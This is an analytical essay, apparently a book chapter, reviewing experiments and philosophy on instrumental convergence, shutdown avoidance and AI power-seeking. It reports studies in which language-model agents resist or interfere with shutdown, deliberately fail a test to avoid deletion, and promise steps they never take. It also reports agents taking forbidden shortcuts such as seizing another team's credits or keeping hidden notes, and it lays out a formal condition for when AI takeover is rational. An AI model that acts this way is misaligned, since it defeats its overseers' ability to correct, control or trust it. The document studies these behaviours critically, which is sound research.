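| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
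|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Detour to block requests, refuse | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Detour to block requests, accept | 17.3 | 25.3 |
| Direct route, accept | 2.1 | 29.2 |

The worst choice under the original goal becomes the best.

Hudson tested this in a grid where the agent has to cross two shutdown squares, each with a button that disables the square. One square represents an authorised request, which the agent can refuse, and the other an unauthorised shutdown. The agent should accept authorised requests and disable the unauthorised square. Hudson trained 64 agents in each of five configurations. The table gives the percentages when both squares were active at the start.

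| Configuration | Reached target | Disabled authorised square | Refused request | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 87.5 | 10.9 | 78.1 | 6.3 |
| Reward of 2 for accepting | 85.9 | 10.9 | 78.1 | 6.3 |
| Reward of 128 for accepting | 85.9 | 10.9 | 75.0 | 9.4 |
| Unable to refuse | 48.4 | 62.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrigibility transformation | 10.9 | 3.1 | 0 | 89.1 |

The transformed agents accepted the requests, as Hudson wanted, and so seldom reached the target. When the authorised square was inactive, they reached the target every time. Most of the agents that couldn't refuse disabled the square instead, so simply banning refusal is not enough.

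It is harder to explain why three quarters of the agents with a reward of 128 refused, since accepting was worth four times as much as the target. In theory, they should even have kept stepping back onto the square until a request came. All the agents trained on 512 runs in which a demonstrator always refused, then on only 1,024 runs of their own. The agents with the large reward probably didn't have time to unlearn the demonstrations, while the transformed agents could learn faster because their reward arrived immediately. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the transformation works than that the alternatives fail.

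In a second grid, the agent collects fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggers a request to change its goal. This is a rare test of goal preservation. Agents with an ordinary reward accepted about 5 per cent of the changes, transformed agents accepted 98 per cent, and agents given a large reward for accepting changes accepted 96 per cent. But the agents given the large reward often ignored ripe fruit beside them to trigger a change.

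Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage an agent from blocking requests if it loses nothing by doing so. Thornley and colleagues' argument has the same limitation, since it assumes that an agent loses something by resisting. Both methods therefore depend partly on how the switch is built.

### Wanting enough instead of the most

Another approach is to limit the goal. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2025) built grids in which an agent gathers food. In one version, more food is always better. In the homeostasis version, the agent can sense how full it is and loses points for having too little or too much. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between runs. The DQN and PPO agents used fully connected networks.

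| Agent | More is always better | Enough is best |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| PPO | 6.14 | −92.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

The hand-written rules show that an agent can do well by eating only what it needs. The learning agents had the same incentive, but did no better than random moves after about a million training steps, or after a single practice run for GPT-4o-mini, an older language model that was also tested only once. The averages don't show whether the agents overate, because the random agent rarely finds food and a score near −91 could therefore also mean starvation. Overeating is the likelier explanation for DQN and GPT-4o-mini, since both could find food when eating more was better.

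An agent with a limited appetite has no reason to hoard, but it may still have a reason to stay on, because it will have to eat again tomorrow. This incentive also depends on how well the agent does. An agent that follows the hand-written rules has a positive score to lose if someone switches it off early, whereas one that keeps losing points would gain from an early end, like the robot in the worked maze that was penalized for every move. Pihlakas's grids don't test this because they have no off-switch, although the planned additions include tests of whether agents tolerate changes to their goals.

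An agent with an unlimited appetite can also gather so fast that it ends up with less. In another of Pihlakas's grids, food grows back more slowly when little is left. An agent moving at random scored 9.04, more than any learning agent and far more than the hand-written rules, which scored 0.64, because it took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread.

### What this means for convergence, and what neutrality costs

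These experiments don't contradict the proofs that most reward functions disfavour shutdown, including the one by Krakovna and Kramar. Thornley and colleagues point out that such theorems assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If a coin were added to one side, an exactly indifferent agent would choose that side, but a neutral agent would still choose at random. A claim that agents converge on avoiding shutdown therefore has to specify what kind of goals they have and how they learned them. A2C and Rainbow behaved differently with the same reward, as did Cullen and colleagues' agents when collecting the same coins.

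Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for convergence was incomplete even for ordinary agents. An agent may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh self-preservation. A request to shut down also carries information. Thorstad's dog would like to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request should make an agent suspect that carrying on would do harm, which gives it a reason to stop if it cares about harm. The DReST grids leave this out because their timer is not a request from anyone.

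Hudson argues that a similar proposal works only if the agent is already trying to do what people want, which is an unsolved problem. Thornley and colleagues offer neutrality as a backup for agents that have learned the wrong goals. They admit that neutrality could be as hard to instil as good goals, but expect it to be easier because run length is simple to measure and reward.

Thorstad also objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. In the two-coin example, it averages 3 while an ordinary agent gets 4, and the usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it is measured separately for each run length. Thorstad notes that the loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins. As a share of the total, however, it can't exceed half if the agent splits its runs evenly between two lengths and does its best in each. With ten equally likely lengths, it could reach 90 per cent.

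Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness in their sense differs from the everyday idea. They argue that outside such grids a neutral agent would act like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their risk of dying, and that such a person can still work well. They have not yet tested this. How well a neutral agent works would also depend on what counts as shutdown. If a flat battery counted, a neutral robot would have no reason to spend time recharging.

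## Running the test on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, passing its text to tools that act on a grid or a computer. Its goal comes from a plain-language instruction instead of the reward function a planner uses. A planner also has no information beyond the maze, while a language-model agent brings what it learned from training text that includes adventure games, stories about machines that fight to survive, and essays on instrumental convergence.

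A builder has more explanations to rule out for a language model's behaviour than for that of a robot trained in a maze. The model may interpret the instruction in a way the builder didn't intend, play a part the scene seems to call for, such as a desperate survivor, or recognise the test and behave differently.

Descriptions of the DeepMind grids have been online since 2017, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* raises the concern that a model could recognise a grid and imitate the safe behaviour without exploring. A builder can get round this by keeping the grid's structure and changing the story. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* turns the off-switch grid into a software deployment, where one action triggers a code review with a 50 per cent chance of halting the work.

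### A key that opens nothing

The nearest equivalent to the useless boots comes from Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave a text map of a maze to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, with instructions that told it to reach the goal square and explained what keys and doors do.

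When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. In the same maze without the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key, which suggests that the model left the shortest path to get the key rather than just picking it up along the way. In a third maze with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time.

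Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The agent that hoarded keys in Langosco and colleagues' maze learned to do so from rewards in that maze, but this model had no such training. A builder who tests a language model with boots, keys or treasure should therefore expect the words themselves to cause some of the behaviour, and could check by renaming the object.

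Some wasted moves happen because the model's internal picture of the grid is wrong. In ordinary mazes without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct that picture. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the picture had been accurate. The reconstructions were rough, but the finding is a reason not to treat every detour as evidence of a goal.

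### Food, energy and poison

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid where each move uses 2 units of energy and each piece of food restores 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt lists these rules but sets no goal.

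If the builder gives an agent no goal, survival can't be a means to anything the builder chose. A planner with no reward function would not rank food above starvation. The models' behavior here comes from their training and from a prompt that describes energy and death much as a survival game would.

In the harshest trials, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. The researchers then added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's didn't change.

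Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, which relaxes when death is only part of a game. But a model that follows the tone of its prompt would behave the same way. The sample was also probably only six trials per condition, since all the percentages are multiples of a sixth. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time.

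Another experiment did give agents a goal, to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe on one map but crossed a poison zone on the other, and the prompt warned that an agent that stepped into the zone would die soon. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied every time on the safe map but only a third of the time on the poisoned one. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time on both.

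This resembles the test of moving the exit to the bottom of a pit. An agent that cares only about the treasure should cross if it has any chance of reaching it, so the models that stayed out weren't protecting their chance of success. They may have valued survival for its own sake, or taken the warning as a hint that the user didn't want them to enter. The models that always complied advanced only about 6.7 squares on the poisoned map, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one, so they probably died before reaching the treasure.

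The format of the map also affects performance. Models collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed the coordinates of nearby objects as when it showed the same scene drawn in text characters, so an agent that starves may simply have misread the drawing.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varies scarcity. Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shared a nine-by-nine grid, and each had to consume a fixed amount of food every turn to stay alive.

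| Food cost per turn | Trades | Attacks | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that co-operation peaks under moderate pressure. But the peak comes from a single run, and the totals fall at the highest cost partly because the agents died so soon that they took only 201 actions, compared with 648 at the lowest cost. As a share of actions, attacks were slightly less common at the highest cost (about 9 per cent, against 12 or 13) and trades were about twice as common. Unlike the learning agents in Gathering, these agents did not become more aggressive as food grew scarcer.

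### Seven office jobs with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven small jobs that an agent does by typing commands on a simulated work computer. They avoided talk of life and death, and gave each job an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules normally forbid.

| Job | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a cloud service within budget | Scale services and request an extension | Take another team's credits |
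| Submit a training job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Use a more privileged account |
| Get a ledger through an audit | Reconcile the accounts | Draw on a restricted reserve |
| Roll out software during maintenance | Pause if maintenance blocks the work | Override the block |
| Save a training run before it ends | Export it and request more time | Interfere with cost controls |
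| Submit an analysis before the computer retires | Use the official tool and request more time | Interfere with the retirement |
| Handle support tickets across shifts | Use the approved handover queue | Keep hidden notes for later sessions |

Several shortcuts correspond to familiar instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation. Others are just useful ways of breaking a rule. The prompt describes the job but not the shortcut, which the agent has to find among the files and tools. A program then checks the state of the computer and records separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it took the shortcut.

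Ten models did each job three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The table gives the number of runs in which an agent took the shortcut. (The counts for B to G follow from the published differences and the overall total.)

| Version | Rule about the shortcut | Other conditions | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forbidden | Baseline | 4 |
| B | Forbidden | Someone monitors the agent | 6 |
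| C | Vague | As in A | 14 |
| D | Forbidden | Success is critical | 4 |
| E | Forbidden | Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 |
| F | Permitted | As in A | 17 |
| G | Permitted | The shortcut doesn't help | 1 |
| H | Forbidden | The official route doesn't work | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent, but the rules permitted it in 18 of those. The rate was 2.0 per cent when the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, and 17.6 per cent when the official route didn't work.

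Shortcut rates also differed widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, and together they account for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, and none of the other six models exceeded 6.5 per cent. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

Versions F and G serve the same purpose as the useless-boots control in the maze. Both permit the shortcut, and they differ only in whether it helps with the job. Agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. If agents had sought spare credits or privileged accounts regardless of the job, or had just tried every tool they found, the two numbers should have been similar.

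This comparison covers only permitted shortcuts, so it doesn't show directly that a shortcut's usefulness leads agents to break rules. The rise from 4 cases to 37 when the official route stopped working is better evidence for that. But that version also needed a tool that could get round the obstruction, so the size of the rise may depend on how easy the tool was to use. Telling the agents that success was critical had no effect on their use of the shortcut.

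Incompetence probably doesn't explain the shortcuts, because the agents finished the job in 98.9 per cent of valid runs when the official route worked. Three language models reviewed the logs of the 86 cases and judged that 83 were shortcuts taken to complete the job. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules before acting.

In one pair of runs, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had each done everything the budget rules allowed and were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and reported that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

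A model that opens the rules may not give them the weight their author intended. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran version H with the two Gemini models on the three jobs that had produced the most cases. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes cut this to 4 of 18: a general reminder to report obstacles, a statement of the specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to record that the job was stuck. Much of the rule-breaking therefore depended on how prominent the rule was and whether the agent had an acceptable way to stop.

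Test recognition is harder to rule out. The researchers found only 11 runs in which a model clearly wrote that it might be in a test, and in ten of these it didn't take the shortcut. But they couldn't read all of the models' reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The office setting makes role-play less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can also play the role of a "resourceful employee".

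These results support the instrumental part of the thesis better than the convergent part. The job changed seven times, but the shortcut changed with it, so the results don't show whether agents would take the same shortcut for different jobs.

### Stopping before the job is done

Shutdown tests on language models cover a single instrumental goal. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly told not to. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instruction and where it appeared.

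Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had already offered a plainer explanation for an early report of this behaviour. The user had asked the model to solve some maths problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from answering them, without saying which mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

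| Instructions | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The measure is strict because any action before complying counts as a failure, even harmlessly looking around. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time under the last three sets of instructions. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Schlatter and colleagues found that clearer instructions helped but didn't always eliminate interference. Google DeepMind tried wording from that group's follow-up work and agreed that it was less effective.

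Test recognition also mattered here. In 33 per cent of the failures without a warning, and 89 per cent of those with one, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the next key will end the game early. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the game.

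These results count against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, but they are consistent with instrumental reasoning, which would give a model a reason to keep running only while it has work to do. LeCun made the same point about the coffee robot, which would have no reason to keep running once it had delivered the coffee. A reader commenting on the post argued that each new instance of a model could work out afresh that shutdown would interfere with its current task, without any lasting desire to survive. One of the researchers accepted that the models might be reasoning this way, but thought the danger manageable if people can set a model's goals and limits in plain language. The reader doubted that instructions could cover every harmful means a model might find useful.

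*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) removes a different ambiguity, about who is asking the agent to stop. It inserts a stop request into a recording of an agent at work and has a model continue from there. The model can check the request's digital signature before it responds. Thornley, a co-author, also works on training agents to be neutral about when they shut down.

The 63,000 tests combined 150 recordings of programming and other computer work with six kinds of request, ten positions in each recording and seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another set of computer tasks, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model, 11.7 per cent on the second set.

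Without the signature check and its accompanying instructions, that model's rate on the same tasks was 47.5 per cent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 per cent. Some of this caution was sensible. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised stop requests in files the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen never did. A test that counts every refusal as resistance would score Gemini above Qwen because of a weakness an attacker could exploit.

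The signature doesn't explain all the remaining failures. On the developers' recordings, 61 per cent of them came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. Across the three sets, the model's stated reason in between 12 and 26 per cent of failures was that the task should come first. An instrumental account would predict that reason, though it may not be the real cause.

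Real recordings also make a test harder to spot. Two other language models estimated how likely each transcript was to be a test. Tests based on developers' sessions scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 they gave a collection of genuine transcripts, while those based on the standard tasks scored 0.95 and 0.98. The tested models may judge the transcripts differently. The method also measures only whether a model stops when asked, so a model that persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score.

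### Changing whose fate is at stake

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, try to separate an agent's concern for itself from its concern for its task. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves the agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to accept a restriction or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4 per cent of episodes. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

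This definition is broad. In 43 per cent of the cases from Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, the model handed the decision back to the person, which many users would welcome. The researchers also checked the agents' actions, which was necessary because in 35 per cent of all cases the agent promised to take the required step and never did.

The most useful part of the design is a set of paired scenarios that keep the decision fixed and change who would be harmed. Agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. The difference is hard to explain as an attempt to finish the task. Another pair suggests a motive other than self-preservation. Agents resisted a request to uninstall themselves and delete their memory in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when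 the memory also held the only copy of a clinic's notes.

Threats to the agent had a larger effect here than urgency did in the office jobs. When the scenario replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of episodes in which an agent resisted and the required step didn't happen fell from 24 to 12 per cent. Role-play could produce the same pattern, because a story about deletion is more likely to prompt a model to act out self-preservation than a story about restrictions. In one comparison, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of resistance only from 68 to 60 per cent. This makes test recognition a less likely explanation, but role-play can occur with or without it.

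### Which explanations each design can rule out

The same model can look dangerous or docile depending on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in 16.7 per cent of the office runs and resisted in 64 per cent of the *SurvAIval* episodes, but failed to stop in at most 1.1 per cent of the tests with signed requests. These figures measure different behaviours, so an average would be meaningless. It is more useful to ask which explanation each comparison makes less likely.

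| Comparison | Counts against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A key with and without a door | The model fetches a tool only when it helps | Associations from games, or a misread map |
| Poisoned and safe routes to a treasure | Survival as a means to the assigned goal | Valuing survival, role-play, or reading the warning as an instruction |
| Useful and useless shortcuts | Attraction to the shortcut itself | Unspoken test recognition, or role-play |
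| Unclear and clear priority for shutdown | A strong drive to survive | A weak drive, or one that instructions override |
| Stop requests with a verified signature | Doubt about who sent the request | Goals learned in training, or efforts to prevent a request |
| The same decision with a different cost to the agent | Finishing the task as the only motive | Role-play |

A test of convergence has to keep the shortcut fixed while changing the goal, and none of these comparisons does that. A builder could do it by adapting the office jobs. The computer would always contain the same pool of spare credits under the same rule, and the agent would get one of 20 unrelated jobs, chosen as carefully as the exits in a maze. The builder would work out beforehand which jobs the credits could help with, then repeat all 20 with credits that can't be spent. If agents took usable credits for most of the jobs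 and left the unusable ones alone, that would be evidence of convergence as well as of instrumental behaviour.

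## Judging what a toy result says about real systems

Even if agents took the usable credits in 18 of those 20 office jobs and always left the useless ones, the result would apply only to those jobs on that simulated computer. A claim about real systems needs further steps, and a toy demonstration helps much more with some of them than with others.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

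- *Goal Realization*: certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad thinks neither informal reasoning nor the theorems have established that claim.

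### Having boots and fetching them

A maze can support Goal Realization directly, through a count of the exits for which the boots help. The count covers only those exits, and one maze is only one situation. (Armstrong found his simplest grid "only mildly supportive" of convergence because the answers changed with the details.)

Bostrom wrote that convergent means increase the chances of achieving a goal, but the boots in the worked maze only get the robot to the exit sooner. It is certain to reach the exit with or without them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that reasoning like Bostrom's needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The discounted reward provides one in a maze, but there is no agreed formula for a goal like "be a good assistant".

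The corridor with ten exits shows the difference between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. A robot that starts with the boots on reaches nine of the exits sooner than it would without them, and the tenth just as fast. A robot that has to fetch the boots first reaches five exits sooner and three later. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow draws the same distinction with money in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and might fail. Almost anything, even a birthday candle, is useful if it comes without effort or risk, so usefulness alone doesn't show that a robot will seek something out.

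Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources so easily that the gap would close. Gallow answers that this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. This answer is only partly convincing, because although the robot's goal determines how much it minds a two-move detour, a more capable robot might need only one move.

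### Goals that restrain each other

Thorstad doubts Goal Pursuit mainly because agents usually have several goals. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter to Thorstad too.

Most robots in mazes have only one goal, but it is easy to add another. Suppose the boots in the worked maze belong to someone, and the robot loses $c$ if it takes them. Before subtracting this loss, fetching the boots raises the value of the trip from 0.430 to 0.531. The loss comes on the first move, so it is discounted to $0.9c$, and the robot leaves the boots whenever $c$ is above 0.112. A penalty of about a ninth of the exit reward is therefore enough to stop the robot from taking the boots, even though they would help it reach the exit just as much as before.

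The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has argued that power-seeking AI could be an existential risk, accepts much of this. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) describes someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip again and again, but it would also mean a month away from home, so staying at home is easily the better choice for them.

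Carlsmith lists five things that decide whether an attempt at takeover is rational for an AI system. They can be combined roughly as follows. Let $p$ be the chance of success, $a$ the value to the AI of having taken over, $h$ its dislike of what it would have to do on the way, $f$ the value of trying and failing, and $v$ the value of its best harmless option. Takeover is rational when

$$p(a-h) + (1-p)f > v.$$

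With $a$ at 1, $h$ at 0.1, $f$ at 0 and $v$ at 0.8, the AI needs a chance of success above 89 per cent, so showing only that $a$ is high establishes very little.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith says the classic argument for AI risk assumes a system that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success is then close to 1, so failure hardly matters. It can also look for a route that it doesn't object to, which brings $h$ down towards 0. The condition then reduces to $a > v$, which even a slight preference for having taken over satisfies. Similarly, if a second pair of boots in the maze lies beside the first and belongs to nobody, the robot takes that pair, and its objection to theft doesn't stop it from getting boots.

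If takeover is hard, all five quantities matter and the argument is much less clear. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that one system could gain such an advantage if capabilities rise extremely fast, but thinks other AI systems might prevent this. People would then depend on those other systems not to seek power themselves, which is another danger.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without wiping out its rivals, because it may also give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. A builder can put a similar weight into a maze and calculate when it stops the robot. But a maze can't show how much weight a real system gives to people.

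### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad argues that the theorems about most goals don't fill this gap. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Their shutdown results don't fill the gap either, because resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Thorstad is right about this, but resistance can do harm even if the system has no such aim, since people can't easily correct a faulty machine that they can't switch off.

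Thorstad also objects to counting permutations. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make crime more likely. Carlsmith cites a similar remark by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car to fail.

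Both comparisons assume that something selects the goals well. Parents and laws did so for Thorstad, and engineers do it for cars. Carlsmith thinks it is an open empirical question whether developers can do the same for AI. Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

Thorstad argues that a misaligned agent would be dangerous only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. An agent that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad considers the key-hoarding agents too simple to be evidence that training could go this badly wrong, since any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone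 with tumours to speed up research.

A model can explain a mistake and still make it. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a useless key even though its instructions explained what keys do, and some agents in the *SurvAIval* scenarios promised to take a step and never took it. These results weaken Thorstad's evidence, but the failures were far from catastrophic, so they don't establish the opposite conclusion.

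In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad also complained that formal models combine great wisdom with great foolishness, because their agents are clever enough to overpower humanity but can't grasp any reason not to. A maze robot fits this description, since it plans perfectly but has no concept of a person. Thorstad grants that a real agent might understand such reasons and ignore them, but says that this needs an argument. A maze can't provide that argument, because its robot doesn't understand the reasons it would have to ignore.

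### Four ways to have more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis against Thorstad and Gallow. In his model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of three or more possible outcomes. The agent assigns a utility to each outcome and maximises expected utility.

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by treating its utilities as random, subject to three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must leave the probability unchanged. Every region of possible utility functions must have nonzero probability. And the agent must almost certainly not value all outcomes equally.

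A ranking of situations is *weakly* convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is certain to choose it. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. A 51 per cent chance is enough for strict convergence, whereas Arbital's definition requires 90 per cent.

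Tarsney then compares four senses in which one situation can give an agent more power than another.

| The more powerful situation offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more | Strict |
| An improvement on the other in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of everything the other offers, and more | Weak only |
| An improvement in every direction on a relabelled copy | Strict |

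Suppose one door leads only to room A, and another lets a robot choose room A or room B. A robot that prefers B takes the second door. A robot that prefers A can get there through either door, so it tosses a coin. If no robot values the two rooms equally, three quarters of random robots take the door with more options.

Suppose one door gives a robot an equal chance of reaching each of three rooms. A second door lets the robot raise its chance of reaching any one room to 40 per cent, leaving the other two at 30 per cent each. Any robot that prefers some rooms to others gains from the second door, whichever room it likes best, and so takes it. Money or computing power might work like this if it improved an agent's chances at whatever it tried.

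Relabelling gives a weaker result, as an example from Tarsney shows. One path leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the robot choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) for the same outcomes. Swapping the names of A and B turns the first path's probabilities into the first option on the second path, which also offers another option. But the robot takes the first path if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A, so the two paths are equally likely. The permutation theorem allows for similar ties.

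Tarsney admits that the proofs are fairly elementary, but thinks they matter because an agent that strictly prefers more power will take some risk to get it. The proofs also cover several of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list.

- If a living agent can produce the same result as its own death by doing nothing, survival only adds options. This idealisation can fail in a maze, where a robot that stands still is not at the bottom of the pit.
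- Information also only adds options, since the agent can ignore what it learns. But this applies to free information, and looking behind the door in the worked maze can waste two moves.
- Resources add power if they help with everything, which Tarsney says takes "quite a bit of idealization".

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so all four definitions may fail to apply. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can cover the remaining cases. Suppose a robot can end up in one of four rooms. The left door lets it rule out one room and leaves an equal chance of reaching each of the other three. The right door lets it raise the chance of reaching one room to 1/2 and leaves a 1/6 chance for each of the others.

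| The robot's goal | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooms are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One room is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A robot that likes every room but one goes left to lower its risk of ending up in the bad room, while a robot that likes only one room goes right for the best chance of reaching it. Which door more robots choose therefore depends on which kind of robot is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals. This is also why someone has to choose a reward distribution before calculating POWER, since no single ranking predicts the behaviour of both kinds.

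### When near-absolute power is within reach

The gaps matter less for an agent that could gain *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, no agent can expect to do better than it would with absolute power.

Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and expects $v$ if it leaves things alone. A gamble would give it absolute power, and so its best outcome, with probability $p$, and its worst outcome otherwise. The agent takes the gamble when $p$ is greater than $v$. An agent that expects 0.3 accepts nearly a 70 per cent risk of its worst outcome, while one that expects 0.95 needs a chance of success above 95 per cent. If success led to the best outcome with a probability of only 0.99, these thresholds would rise to about 0.303 and 0.960.

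We can now predict what the agent will do just from how satisfied it would be without the gamble. We no longer need to know which outcome it prefers or whether it is easy to please in the sense above. This is Carlsmith's inequality with $a = 1$ and $h = f = 0$. Tarsney adds that convergence may be little help in predicting behaviour if no agent can get close to absolute power, as in today's world of many competing parties.

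Absolute power in this sense doesn't necessarily threaten anyone. A robot has it from the start in a maze where it can reach every square and only the square where it finally stops counts. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes scarce when people want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves the analysis of such cases to others.

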